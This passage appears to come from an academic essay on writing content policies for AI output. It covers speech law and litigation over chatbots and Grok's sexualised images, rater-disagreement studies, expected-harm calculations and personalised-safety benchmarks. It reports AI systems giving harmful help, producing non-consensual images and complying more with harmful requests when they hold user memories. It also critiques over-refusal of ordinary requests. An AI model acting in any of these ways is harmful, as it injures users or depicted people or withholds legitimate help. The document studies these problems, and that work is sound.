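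Tests with no such requirement are easier to apply to AI output. If an employer gave its staff a chatbot that made the remark in case 3 every week, an employee could rely on *Harris* without proving that anyone designed the chatbot to make it. The *Whatcott* test would suit a model that publishes articles but fits a private chat badly, because one reader's attitude hardly exposes a group to hatred. Section 18C excludes private acts, and a court would have to decide what it means for a program's output to occur "because of" race.

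A developer borrowing from these tests can reasonably leave out the mental element, since deleting a draft punishes nobody. But in *Counterman*, the recklessness requirement left a margin around lawful speech. A filter that copied only the rest of the threat test would block much that no court would punish, such as a ransom note in a thriller. The developer therefore has to protect lawful speech another way, perhaps with a higher threshold of severity or an equivalent of the "reasonable excuse" in the English proposal.

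### Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output

American legislators who want to regulate chatbots must first consider whether the output counts as speech under the First Amendment. The amendment restricts the government but leaves companies free to set their own content policies, so the dispute is about what the state may require or penalise.

The plaintiff in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company compared its characters to those in video games, which courts already protect. Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case in May 2025. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that the decision depended on how the product resembled protected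 media, not on whether it did, and that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

The ruling was more limited than some reactions suggested. According to a Middle Tennessee State University report, Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the possible answer unfortunate, and the free speech organisation FIRE argued in a brief that the judge had broken with a long tradition of protecting new media. The parties settled, so no higher court resolved the matter.

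One argument against First Amendment protection for AI output is that nobody is speaking. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* draws on a well-known 2021 paper that described language models as stitching words together with no intention to communicate. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, responds chiefly by appealing to the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, and in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) it protected a man's right to read and watch what he liked at home. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), Barthold said that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no First Amendment rights. Barthold adds that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should respond, as a newspaper's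 editors do.

The argument from listeners succeeds against a law that forbids a chatbot to discuss slavery or immigration, because such a law restricts what citizens can find out, regardless of what a language model is. It is a much weaker argument for making a company immune when its product injures someone. Readers have a right to receive newspapers, but newspapers still pay damages for libel. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed with Barthold on the panel about users' rights, but she also stressed that the First Amendment has always had limits and that the open question is which companies in the chain should answer for harm. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center held that some of what developers do in building a chatbot is expressive and much of it is not.

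The Columbia Journalism Review noted that courts had given no definitive guidance by July 2026. The argument has since continued in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. Its defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, is that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A court could accept OpenAI's defence without deciding whether the output was speech.

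### The person in the picture

All the tests so far require somebody to predict or establish how an audience reacts. Sexualised images of real people can do serious harm however an audience reacts. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave all users of its chatbot Grok tools to generate and edit images, and within weeks people were using them to make realistic fake pictures of women undressed. Whether viewers on the social network X were shocked, amused or pleased makes no difference to the complaint of the woman in the picture, who did not agree to it and may learn of it only after thousands of strangers have seen it.

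The clearest legal example of that complaint is the claim British MP Jess Asato filed at the High Court in June 2026. Users had prompted Grok to show her in a bikini and in a video depicting preparations for a sexual assault. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* that she is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Both claims concern what xAI did with information about her, and neither requires a court to find that the pictures were offensive. The difficult issue is whether xAI or the user who typed the prompt made the image.

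xAI has pressed the second answer. In July it sued a South Carolina man over illegal images he had allegedly generated, while it was defending other suits that put the responsibility on xAI itself, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes. The two answers are compatible. A user can intend the image and a company can still be at fault for supplying a tool without reasonable safeguards. In California a group of women are bringing a proposed class action over such images, and Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge refused in September to pause it or move it to Texas.

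The suits that Virginia and Oregon filed over Grok in November 2026 rely on consumer protection statutes, unlike suits that rest on the injury to the person depicted. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards and seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. A state could win such a case by proving that the company misled its customers, without the court ever hearing from the women depicted.

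Minnesota's law, in force from August 2026, goes furthest in removing the audience's reaction from the test. As summarised in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), it forbids companies to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part absent from the original photograph. Someone could check an image against that description without knowing who will see it or how they will feel. The law also imposes strict liability, so the state need not prove that the company intended or knew anything.

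xAI challenged the law as an "overbroad, content-based" restriction on speech. It has support from an unlikely quarter: Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns Grok's image tools and still considers the law far too broad. On MPR News' summary the worry is understandable, since the description would seem to fit a picture that an adult made of herself. Removing the audience from a rule does not make the rule precise. The woman's consent, or the lack of it, is part of what makes the image harmful, and the pixels do not reveal it.

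The courts have not yet decided the constitutional question. In September, a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether the challenge was likely to succeed. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused the law in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. If the judges extend *Counterman*'s reasoning to image generators, Minnesota will need to prove at least some fault. Otherwise, a legislature could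 penalise a company for a harmful image that nobody there foresaw.

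## How far judgements of offence and harm depend on the judge

In *Eatock v Bolt*, a single judge had to imagine how a reasonable member of a group would respond to newspaper articles. Developers usually ask raters instead, average their scores or take a majority vote, and train models and filters on the result. A high score may partly reflect the text, but it also depends on who the raters were and what question they answered.

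### One hundred raters and 150 prompts

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, tried to separate the influence of the text from that of the rater. They had 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with trafficking children. Raters used their own values to place everything in between.

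The researchers had a language model rewrite 5,692 existing prompts at 11 levels of harm, then selected 150 of the results. They aimed to take nearly two-thirds from the three middle levels, where they expected people to disagree. AI models labelled each prompt for features such as whether it involved a crime or harm to a child. The raters answered questions about their age, politics, moral values, empathy and experience of online abuse.

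The prompts' features explained about 27% of the variance in the ratings, while the raters' traits explained about 2%. The raters' share rose to about 7% when the analysis allowed one trait to change the effect of another. For example, education could strengthen the effect of a rater's concern for other people. Raters who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

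The tenfold gap between text and rater in these figures depends partly on the choice of prompts. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to appalling, so most of the variation lay between prompts, and they point out that this limited what raters' traits could explain. With 150 equally borderline prompts, the text would have explained less of the variance and the raters more.

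Knowing someone's traits is also a poor substitute for knowing their own ratings. Age or politics can shift all of a person's ratings up or down, but that cannot explain why the same person is strict about drugs and relaxed about insults. Li and colleagues found traits that changed how much weight people gave to particular harms, but the effects were small. A prediction test gives a better idea of how much individuals matter. When the language model GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's ratings and predicted the other 50, it was wrong by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. People therefore seem to differ in stable ways that the questionnaires mostly missed, although part of the difference may be in how they use the scale, since some people avoid extreme numbers.

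Even the 7% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the analysis used 24 predictors to explain differences among only 100 people, and some of those predictors may fit by chance. Each person also rated each prompt only once, so a rating may reflect a passing mood rather than a settled opinion.

The main drawback for a content policy is that the raters saw only prompts, not replies. One prompt that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm, and a model could answer it carefully or recklessly. The ratings also measured only how harmful a prompt seemed. Prompts that suggested crime or harm to a child scored higher, while those that suggested psychological harm tended to score lower. Ratings based on what alarms people could miss cases like the diet plan in case 4, which might not alarm anyone.

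### Raters in different countries

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, investigated whether a rater's country matters in addition to age, gender and ethnicity. They searched more than a thousand candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from. They then sorted the raters into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

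In six of the datasets, cultural zone improved the prediction of ratings beyond demographics alone. Taken separately, culture and demographics each explained about 5% of the variance between raters on average. This figure is not comparable with Li and colleagues' 2%, which is a share of all the variation in their ratings. Most of the differences between raters remained unexplained, which is unsurprising when the zones are so broad. Guatemala and the Philippines are in the same zone, and in one dataset 97% of the raters came from a single zone.

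A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that, without an adequate mix of cultures, roughly 10% of the items they examined would probably be labelled safe even though people from some part of the cultural map consider them unsafe. The satirical verse in case 5 could easily be one of these items. If nine out of ten raters come from the country where readers find it mild, the average rating will be low, and hiring more raters there will only make that low average more precise. Saakyan and colleagues also found language models unreliable as substitutes for raters from different cultures, though the models could help to pick out items for a more varied group of people to rate.

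### Who is speaking, and where

What raters know about the speaker and the situation can also reverse their judgement of a remark. In *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give the example of "your English is very good", which is a compliment from a language teacher to a student but may be an insult from a white man to a colleague who is not white. They had a language model invent a harmless and an offensive setting for each of 982 such remarks, and asked three raters to judge each remark in its setting. The raters still disagreed on some pairs of remark and setting, and the main test used only the 344 pairs on which all three agreed.

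*Whose Words Hurt?* reports two studies of statements that appear merely to describe a group. How offensive participants found a statement depended on the speaker's intention, the effect on the audience and whether the speaker belonged to the group. Group membership mattered to both conservatives and progressives. But when the researchers asked participants about their principles, or showed them two contrasting cases together, participants tended to say that intention mattered and identity did not. Developers who ask raters to justify their labels may therefore get principles that the raters did not apply when labelling.

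One could see the influence of a speaker's identity as a bias that people reject once they notice it. But identity is relevant on Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt's theory of slurs, because a speaker from the group a slur targets does not usually fit the dominant role. Model output creates a difficulty on either view, because a model belongs to no ethnic group. A rater who sees the ethnic joke in case 2 without an author may imagine one, and two raters may imagine different people.

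Context also changes how people judge requests to a model. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with a safe context and an unsafe one, and about 21 raters judged each of the 900 combinations, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark. Context substantially affected their judgements. Models often disagreed with the raters, and commercial models did so particularly in the safe contexts. Because the researchers designed the contexts to contrast, the results cannot show how often context would change a judgement in ordinary use, but they do give developers reason to distrust labels from raters who saw only a sentence without its context.

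### Reactions, rules and forecasts

A developer can ask raters how they themselves react to an output, whether it breaks a written rule, or how they expect other people to react. The answers may differ. A secular rater might feel no offence at the verse in case 5, report correctly that it breaks a rule against mocking religious figures, and expect believers to be furious. If the dataset records only the label "offensive", nobody can later tell which question the rater was answering.

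*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own views, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a rule. To compare the two, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues divided 60 raters into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

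| What the raters received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

This supports the advice to write the norm down, but it also suggests that a rule as short as "do not rank people by ethnicity" is not enough. Raters may still rely on their own views unless guidelines explain the hard cases. A kappa of 0.78 also does not show that the guidelines were right, because raters could apply an unjust rule just as consistently.

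Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that splitting a rule into factual questions, which a developer might do to make it more objective, changes the verdict. They invented rules for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum, and tested each rule on 2,000 images or texts. Some participants saw the rule and judged whether an item broke it. Others reported only whether the item had certain features, such as a high sugar content, and the researchers inferred from these answers whether it broke the rule. Twenty people judged each item by each method.

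People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The share of raters whose answers implied a violation differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. The gap remained when the researchers told the people reporting features what kind of setting the judgement concerned. Models trained on the factual answers therefore flagged too many violations. Perhaps people hesitate to accuse someone. A rater might readily say that the answer in case 1 contains a slur, but be reluctant to say that it breaks a rule that simply bans slurs.

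The evidence is weakest for comments, which are the closest of the four to model output. Only 3.5% of individual comments showed a significant difference, and chance alone could produce that many at the usual 5% threshold. But the average difference across all 2,000 comments was clear, so the effect probably exists but is small.

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, showed American raters about 2,300 YouTube comments on television news. Raters said how offensive they personally found each comment they saw and how offensive people with other political loyalties would find it. The paper calls the second judgement vicarious offence. Democrats and Independents agreed most about what they personally found offensive, but their kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.43.

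Democrats and Independents agreed with each other most about what would offend Republicans, but neither group predicted Republicans' reactions well. A panel drawn from those two groups would have looked reliable by the usual measure, agreement between raters, and still been wrong. The Law Commission's proposed offence would have required jurors to make a similar prediction about a likely audience's distress, and their agreement would not have shown that they understood that audience.

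Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) analysed the same ratings further in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*. Republicans agreed with one another more when they predicted other groups' reactions than when they reported their own. Perhaps people who differ in what offends them still have similar ideas of what offends their opponents. Independents predicted Republicans' reactions better than Democrats did, so a developer who cannot recruit a certain group may get better predictions of its reactions from some substitutes than from others. But such patterns may not hold for new material. For example, women agreed with one another less than expected about the news comments, but more than expected about a set of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

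### What an average hides

Suppose ten people rate the offensiveness of two outputs from 0 to 100. All ten give a grumpy joke about tourists 50, while five give the satirical verse 10 and five give it 90. Both outputs have a mean of 50, so a filter that blocks anything with a mean above 60 will allow both. But the mean doesn't show that the raters agree about the joke and are sharply divided over the verse. A developer could reasonably leave the joke alone and find out more about the people who gave the verse 90.

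A majority vote can lose even more information. Suppose the same ten people rate a remark that uses "Monday" as a slur, and only two of them know the code. Those two rate it 90 and the others rate it 0. The mean is 18, but a majority vote would label the remark harmless because eight of the raters did not understand it.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined how often such splits occur in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set, they disagreed on 950 posts, and 405 of these (42.6%) divided them only between "hateful" and "offensive". If a policy bans hateful text but allows merely offensive text, one rater's vote can decide whether a filter learns to block such a post.

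Raters disagreed on 67.9% of the posts that the majority labelled offensive, compared with 50.5% of hateful posts and 35.5% of normal ones. This is partly to be expected, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels, so a rater can depart from it by being either stricter or more lenient. Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Raters also highlighted the words that justified their choice, and 58% of pairs who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive" highlighted largely the same words, with some highlighting exactly the same ones. These pairs apparently noticed the same thing but judged its seriousness differently. Still, with three raters per post, Muhumuza and colleagues cannot rule out that the dissenting rater sometimes misread the post.

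A model trained on the majority labels matched them on about 80% of the posts that raters agreed about, but only 58% of the disputed ones. The 58% is less bad than it sounds, because when raters split two to one, one of those three raters chosen at random would match the majority only two-thirds of the time. It is more worrying that the model's confidence averaged 71% when it was wrong about a post on the boundary between hateful and offensive. Training on each rater's labels separately reduced that confidence to about 50%, but made the model less accurate on disputed posts.

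Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train models to report raters' disagreement along with the label. If three out of five raters consider a text offensive, the model should call it offensive with 60% confidence. A developer can see from this figure that people disagree, but not why. Information about the raters can help explain the disagreement, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, lists datasets that record raters' religion, beliefs about free speech or past experience of toxic comments. A developer with such records could check whether the five people who gave the verse 90 had anything in common.

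### What disagreement is evidence of

If raters resemble the people who will read an output, and report their own reactions, their ratings are good evidence of actual offence. An even split over the verse is then evidence that it offends about half of its readers. That alone doesn't mean a developer should block it, because people may not want to remove everything that offends them. In Weerasooriya and colleagues' study, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove only 23% of the comments on general politics that they had found offensive, and Independents wanted to remove 17%.

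Finding out why raters disagree is useful, even though ratings cannot settle whether offence is warranted. The two raters who recognise "Monday" as a slur could explain the code to the other eight, who would probably change their minds. If raters know the same facts and read the text the same way, any remaining disagreement is probably about the norm, and hiring more raters would only show more precisely how many people hold each view.

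Disagreement about harm is different because what happens to the reader is usually a matter of fact. The diet plan in case 4 could make someone ill even if a hundred raters considered it safe. Raters may also disagree because one imagines an athlete and another a teenager who has stopped eating. Each could be right about the reader they have in mind, so a split rating does not mean that the harm is moderate. Asking raters whom they imagined would reveal this, but only evidence about actual readers could show how many the plan would hurt.

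## Whether audience-dependent harm can be written into a policy

A developer must decide what its model may write before it has evidence about the actual readers, so a sceptic could conclude that some audience-dependent harms do not belong in a content policy.

1. A content policy has to classify an output by what the developer or the model knows before delivery.
2. Whether an output does audience-dependent harm turns on facts about the recipient, such as whether she has an eating disorder.
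3. Before delivery, neither the developer nor the model knows those facts.
4. Therefore, no content policy can specify audience-dependent harm.

The premises support only the weaker conclusion that no policy can forbid exactly those outputs that will harm whoever reads them. A policy can still restrict outputs according to their risk of harm. A speed limit outside a school, for example, applies to every driver, although nobody knows whether a child will run into the road. The sceptic can answer that whoever set the limit had to judge how many children walk there and how much delay is worth accepting to protect them. A rule about risky text requires the same kinds of judgement.

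### Whether the harm is in the text

The sceptic's second premise conflicts with a common assumption in AI safety. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, claim that content harm depends only on the output. They consider disinformation, for example, equally harmful whoever asked for it. They contrast this with the harm an AI agent does by acting. A command to delete a user's account is harmless as text, but whether it does harm depends on whether the user authorised the deletion, which the command does not show.

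Case 4 is a counterexample to the claim about content. The same low-calorie plan helps one reader and makes another ill, so no function of the text alone can give the right value for both. Disinformation is a doubtful example too. A false closing time for a polling station can make a local voter miss her chance to vote, but it doesn't harm a journalist who asked for a sample of disinformation. The claim better fits leaked secrets and defamation, two of Li and Zhao's other examples, because the victim is usually someone other than the reader.

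Li and Zhao's account of actions fits the diet plan better, because the harm depends on a fact missing from the text. For agents, they propose a check outside the model that compares each action with the permissions the user has granted. A system can store a list of permissions, but no comparable list of readers' illnesses exists, and few people would want a company to keep one.

Li and Zhao could reply that they mean the harm a text tends to do to its readers in general. But this harm depends on the text alone only if the readership doesn't change. The same strict diet plan is more dangerous on a forum for people with anorexia than on a website for athletes.

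### Whose reaction or welfare counts

A developer can make a rule more definite by naming a reference audience, as courts do when they ask how a reasonable member of a group would react. For example, a rater can apply the rule "Do not write verse that a reasonable believer would find gravely insulting" before anyone else reads the verse.

The drawback is that whoever chooses the audience largely decides the case. In case 5, the model may write the verse if the standard is a reader in the country where people find it mild, but not if it is a reader in the other country. In case 4, using a healthy adult as the reference reader permits the diet plan. Using a reader with an eating disorder rules it out, along with much ordinary advice about losing weight.

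A policy that names no audience still implies one. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that a judge with no information about the user implicitly assumes an average user, which hides how much the risk varies between users.

A developer could write a policy that uses several reference audiences. Wang and colleagues describe KORA, a benchmark that tests how models treat children in three age groups and across eight categories of risk. A developer could similarly check diet advice against a healthy adult, a teenager and a person recovering from anorexia. This would show which of them the advice endangers, but not whether to give it when it suits the adult and endangers the person in recovery. That decision depends on how many readers of each kind there are and how much each stands to gain or lose.

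### Expected harm

A developer can combine those quantities in a formula. Let *x* be the output and *c* the context, meaning whatever is known about the setting and the conversation. The expected harm is

H(*x*, *c*) = Σₐ p(*a* | *c*) × h(*x*, *c*, *a*).

Here *a* stands for a possible recipient, and p(*a* | *c*) is the probability that *a* receives the output in context *c*. The term h(*x*, *c*, *a*) is the harm the output does to that recipient compared with a chosen baseline, with benefits counted as negative harm. The two terms are multiplied for each possible recipient, and Σₐ adds up the results. Using the formula requires knowing how likely each kind of reader is, but not who will actually read the output, so it can work even if the sceptic's third premise is true.

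The numbers in this diet plan example are invented. A thousand people receive the plan. Each vulnerable reader loses 30 units of well-being, which counts as severe harm, and every other reader gains 1. The table compares two possible rules. One permits the plan if it does more good than harm in total, and the other permits it only if the chance of severe harm is at most 1%.

| Vulnerable readers per 1,000 | Total gain | Total loss | Net effect | Chance of severe harm | Net-benefit rule | 1% cap |
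|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 995 | 150 | +845 | 0.5% | Permits | Permits |
| 20 | 980 | 600 | +380 | 2% | Permits | Blocks |
| 100 | 900 | 3,000 | −2,100 | 10% | Blocks | Blocks |

The text of the plan is the same in every row. With 20 vulnerable readers in a thousand, H is −0.38 per reader, a net benefit. If the context raises their number to 100, perhaps because the user is writing from a forum about extreme thinness, H rises to 2.1, a net harm. H crosses zero at just over 32 vulnerable readers, so the two rules disagree whenever the number is between 11 and 32.

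In the middle row, the net-benefit rule allows the plan because 980 small gains outweigh 20 relapses. Many people would object that nobody should become seriously ill so that others can lose weight a little more easily. The cap meets that objection by blocking the plan, but it doesn't count benefits, so it would block the plan even if the plan saved the lives of the other 980 readers.

The cap also has to be on the chance of harm, not the share of readers who are vulnerable. Suppose 2% of the people who ask for a baklava recipe are allergic to nuts. Most of them know it and will not eat the baklava, so the chance that the recipe harms someone who asks for it is far below 2%. People with eating disorders are less able to protect themselves, because many do not regard themselves as ill.

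Instead of refusing or writing the strict plan, the model could write a more generous plan and describe the signs that a diet has become dangerous. If 980 readers gain 0.8 each and 20 lose 5 each, the net effect is 784 − 100, or +684. This is better than the strict plan's result, and it also satisfies the cap if a loss of 5 is not severe. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing between possible answers than for deciding whether to answer.

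The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to supply the numbers. Health surveys can help estimate how many readers are vulnerable, but there is little evidence about how a given answer affects them. Comparing a few lost kilograms with a relapse is a value judgement, whatever units one uses. Small errors also matter, since the net-benefit rule gives opposite results for estimates of 20 and 40 vulnerable readers in a thousand.

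In practice, people use rough categories. The AI judge in Kempermann and colleagues' study estimated how likely and how severe the harm was, assessed whether the answer contained adequate safeguards, and then gave an overall score. Categories such as "rare but severe" involve the same value judgements as exact numbers, without implying a precision that nobody has.

### Finding out who is asking

Information about the user or the setting changes p(*a* | *c*) and sometimes makes the sceptic's third premise false. A developer building an app for a hospital's eating-disorder clinic knows a good deal about the app's readers. An AI agent sending the verse to a congregation already has the congregation's address. In an ordinary chat, the model can ask the user who the audience is.

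Several recent benchmarks measure how much such information helps. *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, presents 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and other sensitive subjects. Slides for the paper use the example "Is it selfish to just want everything to stop sometimes?" A reply that it is fine to want a pause suits a 27-year-old joking about stress at work but could be dangerous for someone considering suicide. When six models received facts about the user such as age, profession and mental health, their average safety score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

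Part of that rise follows from the scoring, because one of the three criteria was how well the reply fitted the user's circumstances, which a model can hardly do without information about them. But Wu and colleagues also showed that a model does not need the whole profile. They designed a system that chooses which facts to ask for and stops when it has enough. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

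Models seldom ask about a user's circumstances unless told to. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a photograph and a question but hid the user's profile. In one example, the photograph shows baklava and the user may be allergic to nuts. Across 5,181 scenarios, the models answered directly 86% to 99% of the time, and no model averaged more than 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of the 12 subject areas. However, every profile contained a hidden risk, so the results do not show how often a model should ask in ordinary use, where someone who photographs a dessert usually does not want questions about their health.

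Sun and colleagues trained a small program to predict which questions need more information before the model answers. Given one question of each kind, it ranks the one that needs more information higher about 98% of the time. A developer would still have to test the program on ordinary conversations, where dangerous questions are much rarer.

Knowing the user's profile does not guarantee a safe answer either. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In et al., 2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. In its tests, 18 models received information about a user's medical condition or criminal record, followed by a request that the researchers considered harmful coming from that user. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of these requests. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, and this rose to 83.5%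 when it first listed what it should avoid for that user. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

A more lasting problem is that the benchmark counts only refusal as safe. One of In and colleagues' examples of a risky request comes from a person with depression who wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. Alcohol may well make depression worse, but a shop that turned away every customer with that diagnosis would be treating them as incapable of running their own lives. In another example, a person with an arson conviction asks how to start a fire quickly. A model that refused would be denying them ordinary help because of their past. Tailoring safety to the user can turn into discrimination unless the policy limits which facts may count against a person, and for what kinds of request.

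### False signals and lost privacy

Users can also mislead a model. In some of their prompts, Pucci and colleagues falsely claimed professional authority or a specialist's approval, or asked on behalf of a friend. A false claim of authority made Qwen, one of the three models, much more likely to comply, while Gemma continued to refuse.

When the context was risky but the request was ordinary, Gemma refused completely about 94% of the time. In a typical prompt, a user disclosed anorexia and asked whether she could eat butter. The clinician rated these refusals as safe, but the specialists whom Pucci and colleagues consulted also warned that a good reply has to combine safety with empathy. A user who is trying to eat normally again might simply need to be told that she can eat butter.

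True information about a user can also mislead a model. Wang and colleagues varied the body mass index in a user's biography but kept the question the same. On a 100-point scale, two models' replies were about 15 points safer for users with a low index than for users with a high one, and the third model's were 25 points safer. Women received somewhat safer replies than men, and White users somewhat safer replies than Black or Asian users. These patterns fit the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women. Heavier people with the same illness got less protection, so conditioning on context shifted the risk onto users who did not fit the stereotype.

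Stored memories can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the memories are accurate and harmless. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memories of a user's hobbies, work and plans. The memories raised compliance rates by between 15.8% and 243.7%. The largest increase was from 9% to about 31%. In one case, a memory that the user liked hiking led an assistant to treat a dangerous request as a question about campfires. The effect was strongest when the memory and the request concerned similar subjects. Adding a step in which the model checked whether it was using a memory to justify complying reduced the problem.

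Age is the clearest example of a developer using context in a live product. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the signals include when a person uses the service, how old the account is and the age the user gave at sign-up. The prediction is directly relevant to case 4 because the system restricts content promoting unhealthy dieting for likely minors, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces age prediction for ChatGPT safety controls*.

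The system makes mistakes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom it placed in the teenagers' version, and who may have to submit an official identity document or a selfie video to another company to get out. An adult account can also move into that version later, since OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change over time. Without an error rate, outsiders cannot tell how many adults the system misclassifies or how many teenagers it misses. Age is also only a rough guide to the danger in case 4, since an age check does not protect a vulnerable thirty-year-old reader.

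Asking a relevant question is usually less intrusive than inferring the answer from someone's behaviour, because the user can see the question and decline to answer. People may be fairly willing to answer. Kempermann and colleagues asked users which facts about themselves they would probably mention when seeking advice, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safety. For the health questions, an average of 4.5 of the users' top five facts were also in the professionals' top five. But people may disclose less in practice than they predict in a survey.

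### Forbidding the act

A developer might avoid all these difficulties by forbidding certain acts, such as ranking an ethnic group as inferior, whatever their effects. But such a rule does not cover case 4, where the act is giving accurate advice.

A policy could forbid a specific act, such as writing a meal plan of fewer than 1,000 calories a day. The developer would choose this rule because of the effect on vulnerable readers, but would need to predict that effect only once, when drafting the policy. A filter could then apply the rule without knowing anything about the reader. This seems to me the most practical answer to those who doubt that a policy can address audience-dependent harm.

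There is some evidence for such a rule. Pucci and colleagues' prompts included requests for one-day plans of no more than 1,000 calories from users who gave no sign of illness. The clinician judged 71.4% of replies to restrictive requests like these unsafe. But a calorie limit would miss many of the replies to neutral requests that the clinician also rejected. It would also block plans for patients whose doctors had prescribed very strict diets, and permit a 1,050-calorie plan that is nearly as dangerous. Any fixed rule will make some errors of both kinds, and a developer can reduce them only by adding exceptions that depend on context, which have the drawbacks already described.

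### When a perfect filter exists

Even if a developer wrote a policy that classified every possible output as permitted or forbidden, the developer might be unable to build a filter that followed it perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out when such a filter can exist. In the paper's model, a policy is a set of forbidden strings of text. A guard is a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes an output, and an exact guard blocks every forbidden string and passes every permitted one.

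For a language model that could produce any finite string, however unlikely, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any string and correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it.

If an algorithm decides the policy, a guard can run it, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a given string is forbidden. They can try the model's possible prompts and random choices in a fixed order until one produces that string. The search must end, since the model can produce every string. They then give the prompt and the string to the guard, which classifies the string correctly by assumption. This procedure is an algorithm for the policy, so the policy is decidable.

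If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a list of corrections could fix them all, and the guard and the list together would decide the policy. A guard that never allows a forbidden string must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

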